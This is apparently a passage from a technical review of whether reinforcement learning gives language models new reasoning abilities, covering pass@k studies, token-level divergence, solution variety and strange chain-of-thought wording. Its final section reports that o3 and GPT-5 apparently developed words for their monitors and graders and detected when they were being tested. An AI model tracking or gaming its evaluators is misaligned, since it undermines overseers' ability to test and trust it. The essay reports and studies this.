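The expansion rate is the share of the starting model's failed problems that the trained model solves within 1,024 tries. The losses in the table can be calculated from the number of problems each model left unsolved.

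| Trained model | Method | Failed by starting model | Gained | Expansion rate | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.22% | 33 |
| ProRL, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.83% | 31 |
| ProRL, version 2 | reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.57% | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.21% | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.93% | 21 |
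| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.38% | 13 |

The gains from reinforcement learning are modest, and each of these four models lost more problems than it gained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork did better because its developers used a higher sampling temperature and adjusted the training to keep its outputs varied.

Even the modest gains may be partly luck. A problem that a base model solves once in 1,000 tries can easily go unsolved in 1,024, but the same model would have a 64 per cent chance of solving it in another 1,024. A second batch of samples from the base models would show how much of the expansion comes from trying again. Without that control, an expansion of 5 or 8 per cent is hard to distinguish from none, although 21 per cent looks more substantial.

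The last two models learned by distillation, that is, from the long written solutions of a stronger model. Their much higher expansion rates show that networks of this size can learn to solve these problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is exploration, since the small models can follow a good line of reasoning but rarely find one by themselves. They acknowledge that the training setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model at every k, but the reinforcement-trained model from the same base did not.

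The teacher in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not test distillation against reinforcement learning in general.

### Lucky guesses and lost variety

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Random guessing would find the right answer to 64 per cent of the problems with 1,024 tries at each, and to practically all of them with 8,192. Wu and colleagues report that with 8,192 tries, ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and ProRL solved 25. Lucky guesses could easily account for a difference that small.

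Lucky guesses could also favour the base model systematically, because training makes final answers less varied. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question and measured the entropy of the final answers. On AIME 2024 it fell from 2.15 nats for ProRL's starting model to 1.24 for ProRL, equivalent to going from eight or nine equally common answers to three or four. A model whose guesses vary more is more likely to hit the right answer by chance. The base model may therefore never really have solved some of the "lost" problems.

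The hand checks by Yue and colleagues, described earlier, count against this as a full explanation. The base model did slightly better on them than the trained model, which had valid reasoning for 23 of the 25 very hard GSM8K problems it solved and for 4 of 6 on AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues also removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, and the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 looked much the same as before. The best evidence is from code, where the curves still cross even though guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. However, Wu and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning looks better when a mathematics answer counts only if the reasoning is also correct.

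The loss of variety affects solution methods as well as final answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared it with the base model on 240 questions, using 16 responses per question from each model. A language model described the approach in each response, and the researchers grouped matching approaches into "routes". Checking every case and deriving a formula would count as separate routes, even though rewriting the same derivation in different notation would not add a route. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the biggest drops in coding. On one coding question, the base model used three routes, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used the same one of those three.

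In 12.7 per cent of its responses, the trained model used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding problem, about finding patterns that occur near each other in a string, all 16 base model responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used binary search.

This result is interesting because it concerns methods and not just scores. But it is weak evidence that the base model almost never uses the new routes, because a route missing from 16 samples could still have a probability of up to 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The base model's next 16 responses would presumably contain some new routes too, and that is the figure to compare with 12.7 per cent.

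Cheng and colleagues also propose a simple model of how training can widen coverage on some tasks and narrow it on others without creating any new strategy. In their model, a policy picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the most training problems, weighted by how similar those problems are to the current one. The favoured strategies keep their relative probabilities from the base model, and the other strategies disappear.

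For example, suppose the base model picks strategy A with probability 0.899, B with 0.1 and C with 0.001, and only C works on a new problem. If training favours B and C, the chance of picking C rises to about 1 per cent, and 1,000 tries will almost certainly solve the problem, compared with a 63 per cent chance before. If training favours A and B, C disappears and the model can no longer solve the problem. Single-try accuracy on the training problems may rise in both cases. The example is greatly simplified and assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show that real training never creates a new one. It does show that a higher pass@1,024 doesn't prove that training has created one.

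### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), the Nvidia researchers behind ProRL, were more optimistic. They argued that earlier training runs were too short and too concentrated on mathematics, where base models are already strong. ProRL adds several measures to keep the model exploring, including periodic resets of the reference model. They reported the largest gains on tasks where the base model did badly.

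Wu and colleagues retested the released model on 15 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, with up to 16,384 tries. They concentrated on tasks that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the base model. On nine kinds, both models eventually solved everything. On three, the base model overtook ProRL as the number of tries increased. In a task about family relationships, for example, ProRL solved 84 per cent of the questions with one try, while the base model solved 14 per cent. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved all of them and ProRL solved 88 per cent.

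ProRL kept a lead on the other three tasks: graph colouring and boxnet, both described earlier, and arc_1d, in which the model must find the rule that transforms one row of digits into another. On arc_1d, it led by 68 per cent to 57 per cent with 2,048 tries.

The exact figures at large k may be unreliable. When tries come from a single pool of samples, doubling their number should raise the score by at most about twice as much as the previous doubling did. In the graph colouring task, going from 512 to 1,024 tries raised the base model's score by 4 points, and going from 1,024 to 2,048 raised it by another 36. The dice and arc_1d figures have similar jumps. These jumps seem more likely to come from a difference in sampling or scoring between the smaller and larger numbers of tries than from luck, so the size of ProRL's remaining lead is uncertain.

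Boxnet has the best independent support. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model only on mathematics, and its boxnet score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one try and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 tries. This makes it less likely that ProRL's lead came only from practising the same puzzles, but it also suggests that the gain may not be a new way of solving boxnet. Wu and colleagues propose more ordinary explanations. The base model may be able to do each part of the task but seldom get all the parts right together, or it may seldom write the answer in the required structure. They corrected many formatting errors before scoring, so formatting alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

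The clearest case of reinforcement learning succeeding from a starting success rate of zero is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). To create a task that could not have appeared in pretraining data, the researchers invented a programming language for Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject all others.

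The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. It solved none of 100 test problems in 128 tries each. For any one problem, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. But if the problems are about equally hard, the 12,800 failures together imply a rate below roughly one in 4,300.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because no answer ever passed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but then progress levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test. A program can earn a lot of partial credit without being close to correct. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where "reject" is the right answer.

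Training with partial credit had brought the model to the point where it occasionally produced complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed all their tests. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all 100 test problems. They call this sudden rise "grokking", a term for a network abruptly mastering a task after a long period without visible progress.

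A very low success rate would explain the long plateau. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. If 0.01 per cent of answers were correct, a correct program would turn up about once every 13 steps, or about 35 times in 450 steps. The model would have few successes to learn from, but each one makes the next more likely.

This fills a gap in the work of Clay and colleagues, where graded rewards never taught a target to a model that started with no successes. It also fits the theory of partial credit described earlier. Best-of-n sampling from the starting model would need at least thousands of draws per problem to do what the trained model does routinely.

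It is less clear what the model learned. It may have found a new strategy, as Sun and colleagues believe, or it may have already known roughly what to do but almost never managed to write a long program in an unfamiliar language without a mistake. Giving the starting model a few worked examples in the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations. If its success rate then jumped, unfamiliarity with the language was much of the problem.

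A different task, in which models write programs that simulate bouncing balls, tested how far such skills transfer. Trained models could handle harder versions of what they had practised and combinations of skills they had learned separately, although less well as complexity grew. The models did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

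### Similar gains without training

Another way to test whether reinforcement learning adds anything is to look for the same gains in the base model. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method uses no reward and no training. It tries to sample from the base model's distribution with every whole text's probability raised to a power α above 1 and rescaled:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

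Sharpening the distribution over whole texts is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose the base model starts a solution with "Let" 60 per cent of the time and with "Since" 40 per cent. "Let" has six equally likely continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 0.1. "Since" has only one, so that text has a probability of 0.4. With α at 4, sampling at the equivalent low temperature produces "Let" 84 per cent of the time. Sharpening whole texts produces "Since" 98 per cent of the time, because the text that starts with "Since" is four times as probable as any text that starts with "Let".

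Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator, so the algorithm repeatedly rewrites a draft from some point onwards and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing its probability with the old version's. This needs many more tokens per answer than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du reported single-try accuracy close to that of GRPO-trained models, and sometimes above it, on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, without the usual loss of variety.

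If so, much of what reinforcement learning adds on such benchmarks was already present in the base model's probabilities. But the method can only widen the gaps between those probabilities. When α is 4, an answer that is 1,000 times less probable than its rival becomes a trillion times less probable, however good it is. The method would therefore not help with the Manufactoria problems if correct programs are improbable there, or with any task where the base model gives wrong answers a higher probability than right ones. It explains ordinary gains well, but explains little about the rare cases where training leads to outputs the base model almost never samples.

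### New solutions and newly reliable ones

The tables by Wu and colleagues will usually list a problem as preserved even if its success rate rises from one in 4,000 to 99 per cent, because the starting model has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 tries. The tables therefore miss a large practical change, since users now nearly always get a correct answer on the first attempt, where before they needed thousands of tries and a checker to find one.

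The preserved problems, which both the base model and the trained model can solve, vary in how rare correct solutions were before training. On a hard version of the graph colouring task, single-try accuracy rose from 12 to 96 per cent, so correct solutions were never rare. On the dice problems, with eight tries per problem, the starting model solved 2 per cent and ProRL solved 92 per cent. Counting the problems a model can solve in a very large number of tries (k) is a fair test of whether training creates abilities from nothing, but a poor test of whether it makes rare outputs common, because as k grows, more of those outputs are counted as things the base model could already do.

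Limited sampling also makes it hard to show that a base model can't solve a problem. None of the problems that only a trained model solved is known to be impossible for its base model, and even the largest budget in these studies, 16,384 tries, can't rule out a success rate of one in 10,000. The Manufactoria result comes closest to showing a base model success rate of zero. But in that experiment the researchers chose the task, supplied partial credit and timed the switch between rewards, and ordinary training runs on mathematics don't have comparable help.

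All of this evidence comes from fairly small open models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the MATH-Beyond models have at most 8 billion, and several of the runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Larger models may explore better, because they more often reach a complicated solution by chance, which training can then reinforce. They may also have less to gain, because their base models already solve more problems. The smaller losses in the 14-billion-parameter models fit either explanation. To decide between them, researchers would need the same counts for a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems the base model solves at a very low but known rate.

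## Token-by-token comparisons of base and trained models

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng et al.) looks for the choices within an answer that training changed, which a count of solved problems doesn't reveal. It studies two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-32B and SimpleRL. SimpleRL used a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem, and the paper measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained and base models' predictions at every position in those answers.

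The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Similar patterns appeared on AIME 2025, on a set of graduate-level science questions, and in models trained from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

Some of this agreement is trivial. After "12 × 12 =", any competent model will write 144, and at most of the low-divergence positions the base model already gave one token a fairly high probability. The main figures also use distributions truncated by top-p at 0.7, which hides some changes. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.71 and the trained model gives it 0.999, truncation leaves only that token in both cases and the measured divergence is zero. If there is only one other possible token, the KL before truncation is 0.34 nats, and a hundred such positions would add 34 nats. But when the researchers repeated the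 measurement with estimates of the full distributions, the vast majority of positions still showed almost no change, so truncation doesn't explain the pattern.

The changes are most common near the start of an answer, where the model picks an approach, and become slightly more common again near the end, where it formats the result and stops. The word alone doesn't determine whether the models diverge. "The" is one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models agree at most of its occurrences. SimpleRL mainly changed predictions the base model was uncertain about, while DAPO also overturned some confident ones.

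### Supervised fine-tuning changes more

Training on demonstrations changes many more token positions than reinforcement learning does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that it diverged more from the base model throughout its answers than the model trained with DAPO. Fine-tuning also promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model more often than DAPO did. However, the two models were trained on different data.

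Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics questions with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and fine-tuned another on Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to the same questions. The KL divergence from the base model was much lower after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, both on mathematics and on unrelated tasks. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7 per cent to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with the better of two fine-tuned versions.

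Two other comparisons found similar results. *SRFT* (2025) reports that changes in token probabilities cluster near zero after reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and are much larger after fine-tuning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) finds that GRPO shifts only a very small set of tokens, mostly those related to computation and reasoning.

The training method can't be credited with the whole difference, because the training data also differed. In the studies by Meng and Huan and their colleagues, the fine-tuned model imitated another model's writing, so it had a new style to learn as well as any new mathematics. The reinforcement-trained model learned from its own answers, which it was already likely to produce. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers would be a better control. Still, the contrast fits the earlier finding that distilled models solved far more of the problems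 their starting models had failed.

### How unlikely were the promoted tokens?

Meng and colleagues found that large changes at a single position came much more often from reordering tokens that were already likely under the base model than from promoting one it would almost never sample. At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. In about 30 per cent of cases, it was already the base model's most likely token.

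Only about 5 per cent of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. This is good evidence that training on checked mathematics answers seldom relies on individual tokens that are very rare in context, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of training. Researchers haven't made the same measurement for the summaries with invented words that training on a learned reward produced at 250 nats, and the result there would probably be very different.

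The clipping limit may partly explain the difference between DAPO and SimpleRL. GRPO and its relatives stop pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds a set multiple, usually 1.2, of its value when the policy sampled the batch. *DAPO* (2025), the paper that introduced the DAPO method, points out that this constrains rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the limit applies, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. The DAPO method raises the limit to 1.28 and drops the KL penalty.

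Under the usual clipping limit, a token needs at least 22 batches to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 16 under the looser limit. A token that starts at one in a million needs at least 72 batches to reach 0.5 under the usual limit and 54 under the looser one. So clipping slows the rise of rare tokens but doesn't prevent it, provided they appear in the samples.

Meng and colleagues tested the limit separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, once with each setting. Training with the looser limit changed more positions and overturned more of the base model's confident predictions. It also substantially increased the share of promoted tokens with very low base probabilities, though such tokens remained uncommon. The largest changes, however, were bigger under the stricter limit.

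How far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base can depend on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the same measurements to 30 mathematics problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight tries. Even on these problems, GRPO stayed close to the base model at most token positions. RLRT, a method designed to encourage exploration, diverged strongly from the base model at far more positions.

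### Swapping tokens between models

To test whether the few changed tokens caused the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues combined the two models within a single answer. In one setup, the base model wrote the answer, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, the trained model supplied the next token and the base model continued from there. In the other, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model supplied the tokens where the divergence was high.

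The table gives the AIME 2024 results. The counts leave out positions where the swap made no difference to the token.

| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
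| DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing about 4 per cent of the base model's tokens raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's, and changing 5 per cent of SimpleRL's tokens removed its advantage. Swapping in DAPO tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly, so the location matters. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps allowed per answer. The first few swaps already helped, and no single swap accounted for most of the gain.

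This is stronger evidence than the divergence figures alone, because the researchers changed the tokens and saw accuracy change. Part of the result follows from the design, however, because a mixture that uses the trained model wherever the two models disagree will tend to behave like the trained model, and with a threshold of zero it would be the trained model. The interesting result is that changing so few tokens was enough to produce the effect.

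At each position, the trained model chose a token based on all the text so far, so what it had learned could affect the whole answer. The 38 tokens therefore aren't hints that someone could write down in advance. Most of the swapped tokens looked reasonable, and a reader would often consider either choice equally good. Meng and colleagues conclude that training steers the base model towards lines of reasoning that it could already follow. The experiment supports this conclusion for the steps between swaps, but it doesn't measure how often the base model would make all the right choices by itself.

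### How small changes make a rare sequence

Because probabilities multiply along an answer, a few changed tokens can make a sequence extremely rare under the base model. Suppose a trained model gives each of ten tokens a probability near 1, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.01. The base model would sample all ten with probability $10^{-20}$, and together they add about 46 nats to the KL. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, these ten are 1 per cent of the positions and add less than 0.05 nats per token when averaged over the whole answer.

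If the base model gives each choice a probability of 0.3 instead, the product is about $6\times10^{-6}$, or 12 nats. Finding that sequence would take about 170,000 draws on average, which is possible but takes a lot of compute, whereas no realistic amount of sampling would find the first sequence.

How unlikely an output is depends as much on the number of choices as on how unlikely each one is. If the base model gave each of the 38 tokens that brought it up to SimpleRL's accuracy a probability of 0.3, they would also total 46 nats, yet none would count as rare in the tail test.

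Even with only 5 per cent of tokens in the tail, a whole DAPO answer may be very improbable under the base model. In the swapping experiment on AIME 2025, an average of 326 positions per answer exceeded the 0.1 threshold. If DAPO's most probable token had a base probability below 0.01 at 5 per cent of these positions, there would be about 16 such tokens per answer, and the base model would sample all 16 with a probability below $10^{-32}$. This is a rough estimate, because the 5 per cent comes from a different set of answers and DAPO doesn't always sample its most probable token.

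These tiny probabilities apply to one particular sequence of token choices. Counting correct answers reached by any method, the base model gets 8.2 per cent right on AIME 2024 and SimpleRL gets 25.5 per cent, only about three times as many. So SimpleRL can write solutions that the base model would almost never reproduce token for token, even though the base model solves many of the same problems in other ways. Behaviour rates can distinguish these cases from ones where the base model has no workable alternative, which token-level divergence can't do.

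Comparisons on the trained model's own answers take the openings of those answers as given. They also can't detect solutions that the model has stopped writing, because those never appear in the sample.

### Solutions lost at the first step

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle whose solutions a computer can list in full. The model gets three or four numbers and has to combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance, so these two share the entrance "4 ×". On average, a problem had about 2.5 possible entrances.

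Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also studied a public GRPO run that started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They drew 320 answers per problem and measured the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once.

| Model | Correct with one try | Valid solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
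| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

In both runs, accuracy rose while the variety of solutions fell from its level early in training. The base model found even fewer solutions than the final PPO model, but fewer than 3 per cent of its answers had a valid format, so its figure probably reflects formatting more than arithmetic. Later training therefore narrowed the range of solutions that earlier training had made available. On the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both steps 50 and 275, the share of solutions found fell from 56 to 29 per cent, so failures on hard problems don't fully explain the narrowing.

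To locate the loss, Zhou and Li used their solver to write out 1,530 valid solutions and compared how probable each one was at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. The average log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token up to the first arithmetic operator and by 0.28 nats per token after it. In the GRPO run, the corresponding drops were 8.08 and 0.71.

Per token, the PPO difference is sixteenfold, but the opening is only about two tokens long. Over a whole solution, the opening lost 8.5 nats, making it about 4,900 times less likely, while the rest lost 3.1 nats, making it about 21 times less likely. The solver's phrasing may also have exaggerated the effect. In the GRPO run, its opening tokens already had an average probability of about one in 900 at step 25, so some of the later drop may reflect the model moving further from the wording rather than from the arithmetic.

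A second experiment depends less on the exact wording. Zhou and Li gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it finish. With the opening supplied, the model completed a valid solution 11.3 per cent of the time at step 50 of the PPO run and 21.2 per cent at step 275. When it had to find the opening itself at step 275, the rate was 1.8 per cent. The model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

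The model used each of 28 entrances at least 5 per cent of the time at step 50 but never in 320 tries at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the later model completed 53 per cent of attempts, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier one. Judging by sample counts alone, these solutions would seem lost, but one short phrase was enough to recover many of them. This worked less well for rarer solutions. In a broader test of 276 entrances that the later model never used, the completion rate was only 8.7 per cent.

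The same study also weakens the idea that reinforcement learning only teaches a model which approach to pick. Zhou and Li attributed about a third of the PPO model's accuracy gain between steps 50 and 275 to choosing better approaches, and about two thirds to completing solutions more reliably.

Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so the first calculation in each answer served as a proxy for how the solution starts. Its entropy was 30 per cent lower in the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-7B than in the base model, and 41 per cent lower for the 14-billion-parameter pair, while pass@64 hardly changed. On one word problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct answers worked backwards from the final total. None of SimpleRL's 64 answers did, and 53 of them set up the same equation. This example shows that working backwards became less common, but 64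 answers are too few to show that it almost disappeared.

How much reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs depends on the model's earlier training. In the OLMo-3 series of 7-billion-parameter models, which had learned from demonstrations and then from preferences, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 51 to 61 per cent and reduced the entropy of the first calculation by only about 10 per cent. On Countdown, Zhou and Li fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on up to four different solutions per problem. It then found 71 per cent of all valid solutions in 320 tries, with 33 per cent accuracy on a single try. When they trained that model further with GRPO, the entropy of its responses fell to 0.085 nats, which suggests that it was losing the variety it had learned from those solutions.

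## Strange wording in released models

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote some of the strangest text published from a released model. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning and normally shows users only a summary of the chain of thought, but in 2025 its researchers and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published raw excerpts. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces one that includes the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". o3 then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" ten or more times.

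None of the published accounts discussed here gives this text's probability under o3's base model, which OpenAI hasn't released, though it seems very unlikely that a base model would write it. The evidence consists of word counts, comparisons between training stages, and judgements of readability.

### Ordinary words with new uses

According to figures that 1a3orn cites, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its reasoning during tests of honesty and obedience. The lower figure in the tests counts against the idea that o3 used such words to hide its plans, since that is where it would have had something to hide.

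A ratio of 8,344 is about 9 nats for each use of the word. That is a large change, but it is relative to human text in general, not to what the base model would write at the same point. In the middle of a chemistry problem, the base model might be even less likely to write "marinade". After several lines of "illusions illusions", it might be much more likely to write "illusions" again, since language models tend to repeat recent patterns in their context.

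Other words kept their grammatical role but changed their meaning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on. Later it used them more often, and more often to mean whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading it. The researchers noticed these terms only through extensive manual reading, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to spot.

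The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes detected that it was being tested but seemed to name the wrong tester, Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not have been a mistake, if "Redwood" had become GPT-5's general word for testers.

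These comparisons follow one model through training, so they are better evidence of a change than a comparison with web text. They show that the early model rarely used the words in the new sense, but not that it almost never did. A perplexity test under the base model could easily miss such a change, because "watchers" is a normal word in a sentence about being observed.

Later OpenAI models produce similar text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints an excerpt from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that includes "Ear illusions" and several sentences that break off at a stray pair of quotation marks. Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from 2026, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones.

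### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Language mixing is easier to study in DeepSeek's models, because the company published its training method and the weights. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model's output was hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. They connect the mixing with the base model's training data, which was mainly in those two languages.

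If they are right, language mixing was probably not very rare in the base model. If the base model switched language at one sentence in 1,000, for example, a chain of thought with 300 sentences would have a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one switch. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, so length alone could explain some of the mixing.

To reduce language mixing in R1, the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. The preprint version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, that proportion stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. The steady increase in mixing without the reward is good evidence that reinforcement learning caused it, at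 least in that model.

Little in the training recipe would have stopped R1-Zero from drifting away from its base model. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, so moving 100 nats from the reference model lowered the objective by only 0.1. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so for the last 400 the penalty was based on distance from a model that had already trained for 10,000 steps.

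The clipping limit was also very loose in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. A token's probability could rise elevenfold in one batch before the limit applied, compared with the usual factor of 1.2. At that rate, a token could go from one in a million to 50 per cent in 6 batches instead of 72, provided it appeared in the samples.

*DeepSeek-R1* also tracks individual words over R1-Zero's training. The word "wait", which the model came to use when reconsidering its reasoning, was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The total count of reflective words, including "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold. Longer answers probably account for part of that increase, and best-of-n sampling with a few dozen draws could easily produce a sevenfold rise. The late rise of "wait" is more interesting, but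 the paper gives no rate for the base model.

### A legibility test of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1. The study divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and scored each chunk for illegibility, where 1 meant clear text and scores above 5 meant text that was hard to follow.

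R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Their worst passages mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, but their final answers were coherent. In one response, R1 changed the name of the chemical benzyne to "benz Sibelius". The Claude models were much more legible. Illegible passages were more common later in a chain of thought and on harder questions.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegible text, and Jose takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning caused the problem in R1 and R1-Zero. This is the study's closest comparison with a base model, but the name DeepSeek-V3 normally refers to the finished chat model, and R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Chat models also write much shorter answers, so they are less likely to reach the point where reasoning models become hard to read. Even a model with no illegible answers in 198 samples could still produce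 them up to 1.5 per cent of the time.

Random sampling can also produce strange words. If very unlikely tokens have a combined probability of one in 10,000 at each position, a 10,000-token chain of thought has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Once one appears, the model continues from text that contains nonsense, which makes further nonsense more likely. So some illegible text may come from the nearly uniform component that Hewitt and colleagues describe.

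The result for R1 is also doubtful. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the study's code with R1 hosted by a different company and found no answers with a score above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. The model also answered more questions correctly, particularly those where its original reasoning had been illegible. This suggests that the copy of R1 in the original study may have been faulty. Another reader, commenting on the rerun, reported similar difficulty reproducing the original result. The rerun covered only R1, so it does not refute the findings for R1-Zero and QwQ, but they need the same check.

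A more direct test would be the perplexity comparison described earlier, using DeepSeek-V3-Base to score R1-Zero's reasoning, or QwQ's base model to score QwQ's. The weights are public, but none of the studies described here reports this measurement. The trained model's own probabilities would also help separate the words that training made likely from those that came from unlucky sampling. If R1-Zero gave "Sibelius" a tiny probability at the point where it wrote it, reinforcement learning hadn't taught it to write that word there.

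### A by-product of rewards that ignore wording

The reward may simply not penalise strange wording. A program that checks only the final answer gives clear and incoherent reasoning the same score. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a stray "marinade", the update makes that word more likely along with the useful steps around it. When the word is equally common in right and wrong answers, the increases and decreases cancel on average, but not in every batch. The word's probability can therefore drift, and the reward doesn't correct it.

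1a3orn suggests that a model may keep using a strange word because it happened to appear in successful attempts, as an athlete might keep wearing red socks after a few important wins in them. The language may also drift at random, without any particular word becoming linked to success.

Meta's report on CWM, a coding model, gives more direct evidence. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became less common early in reinforcement learning. It could increase again later, when some answers that contained it succeeded and training reinforced them. This supports the by-product explanation, but it also means that the starting model already wrote some gibberish, so training in this case made an existing fault more common.

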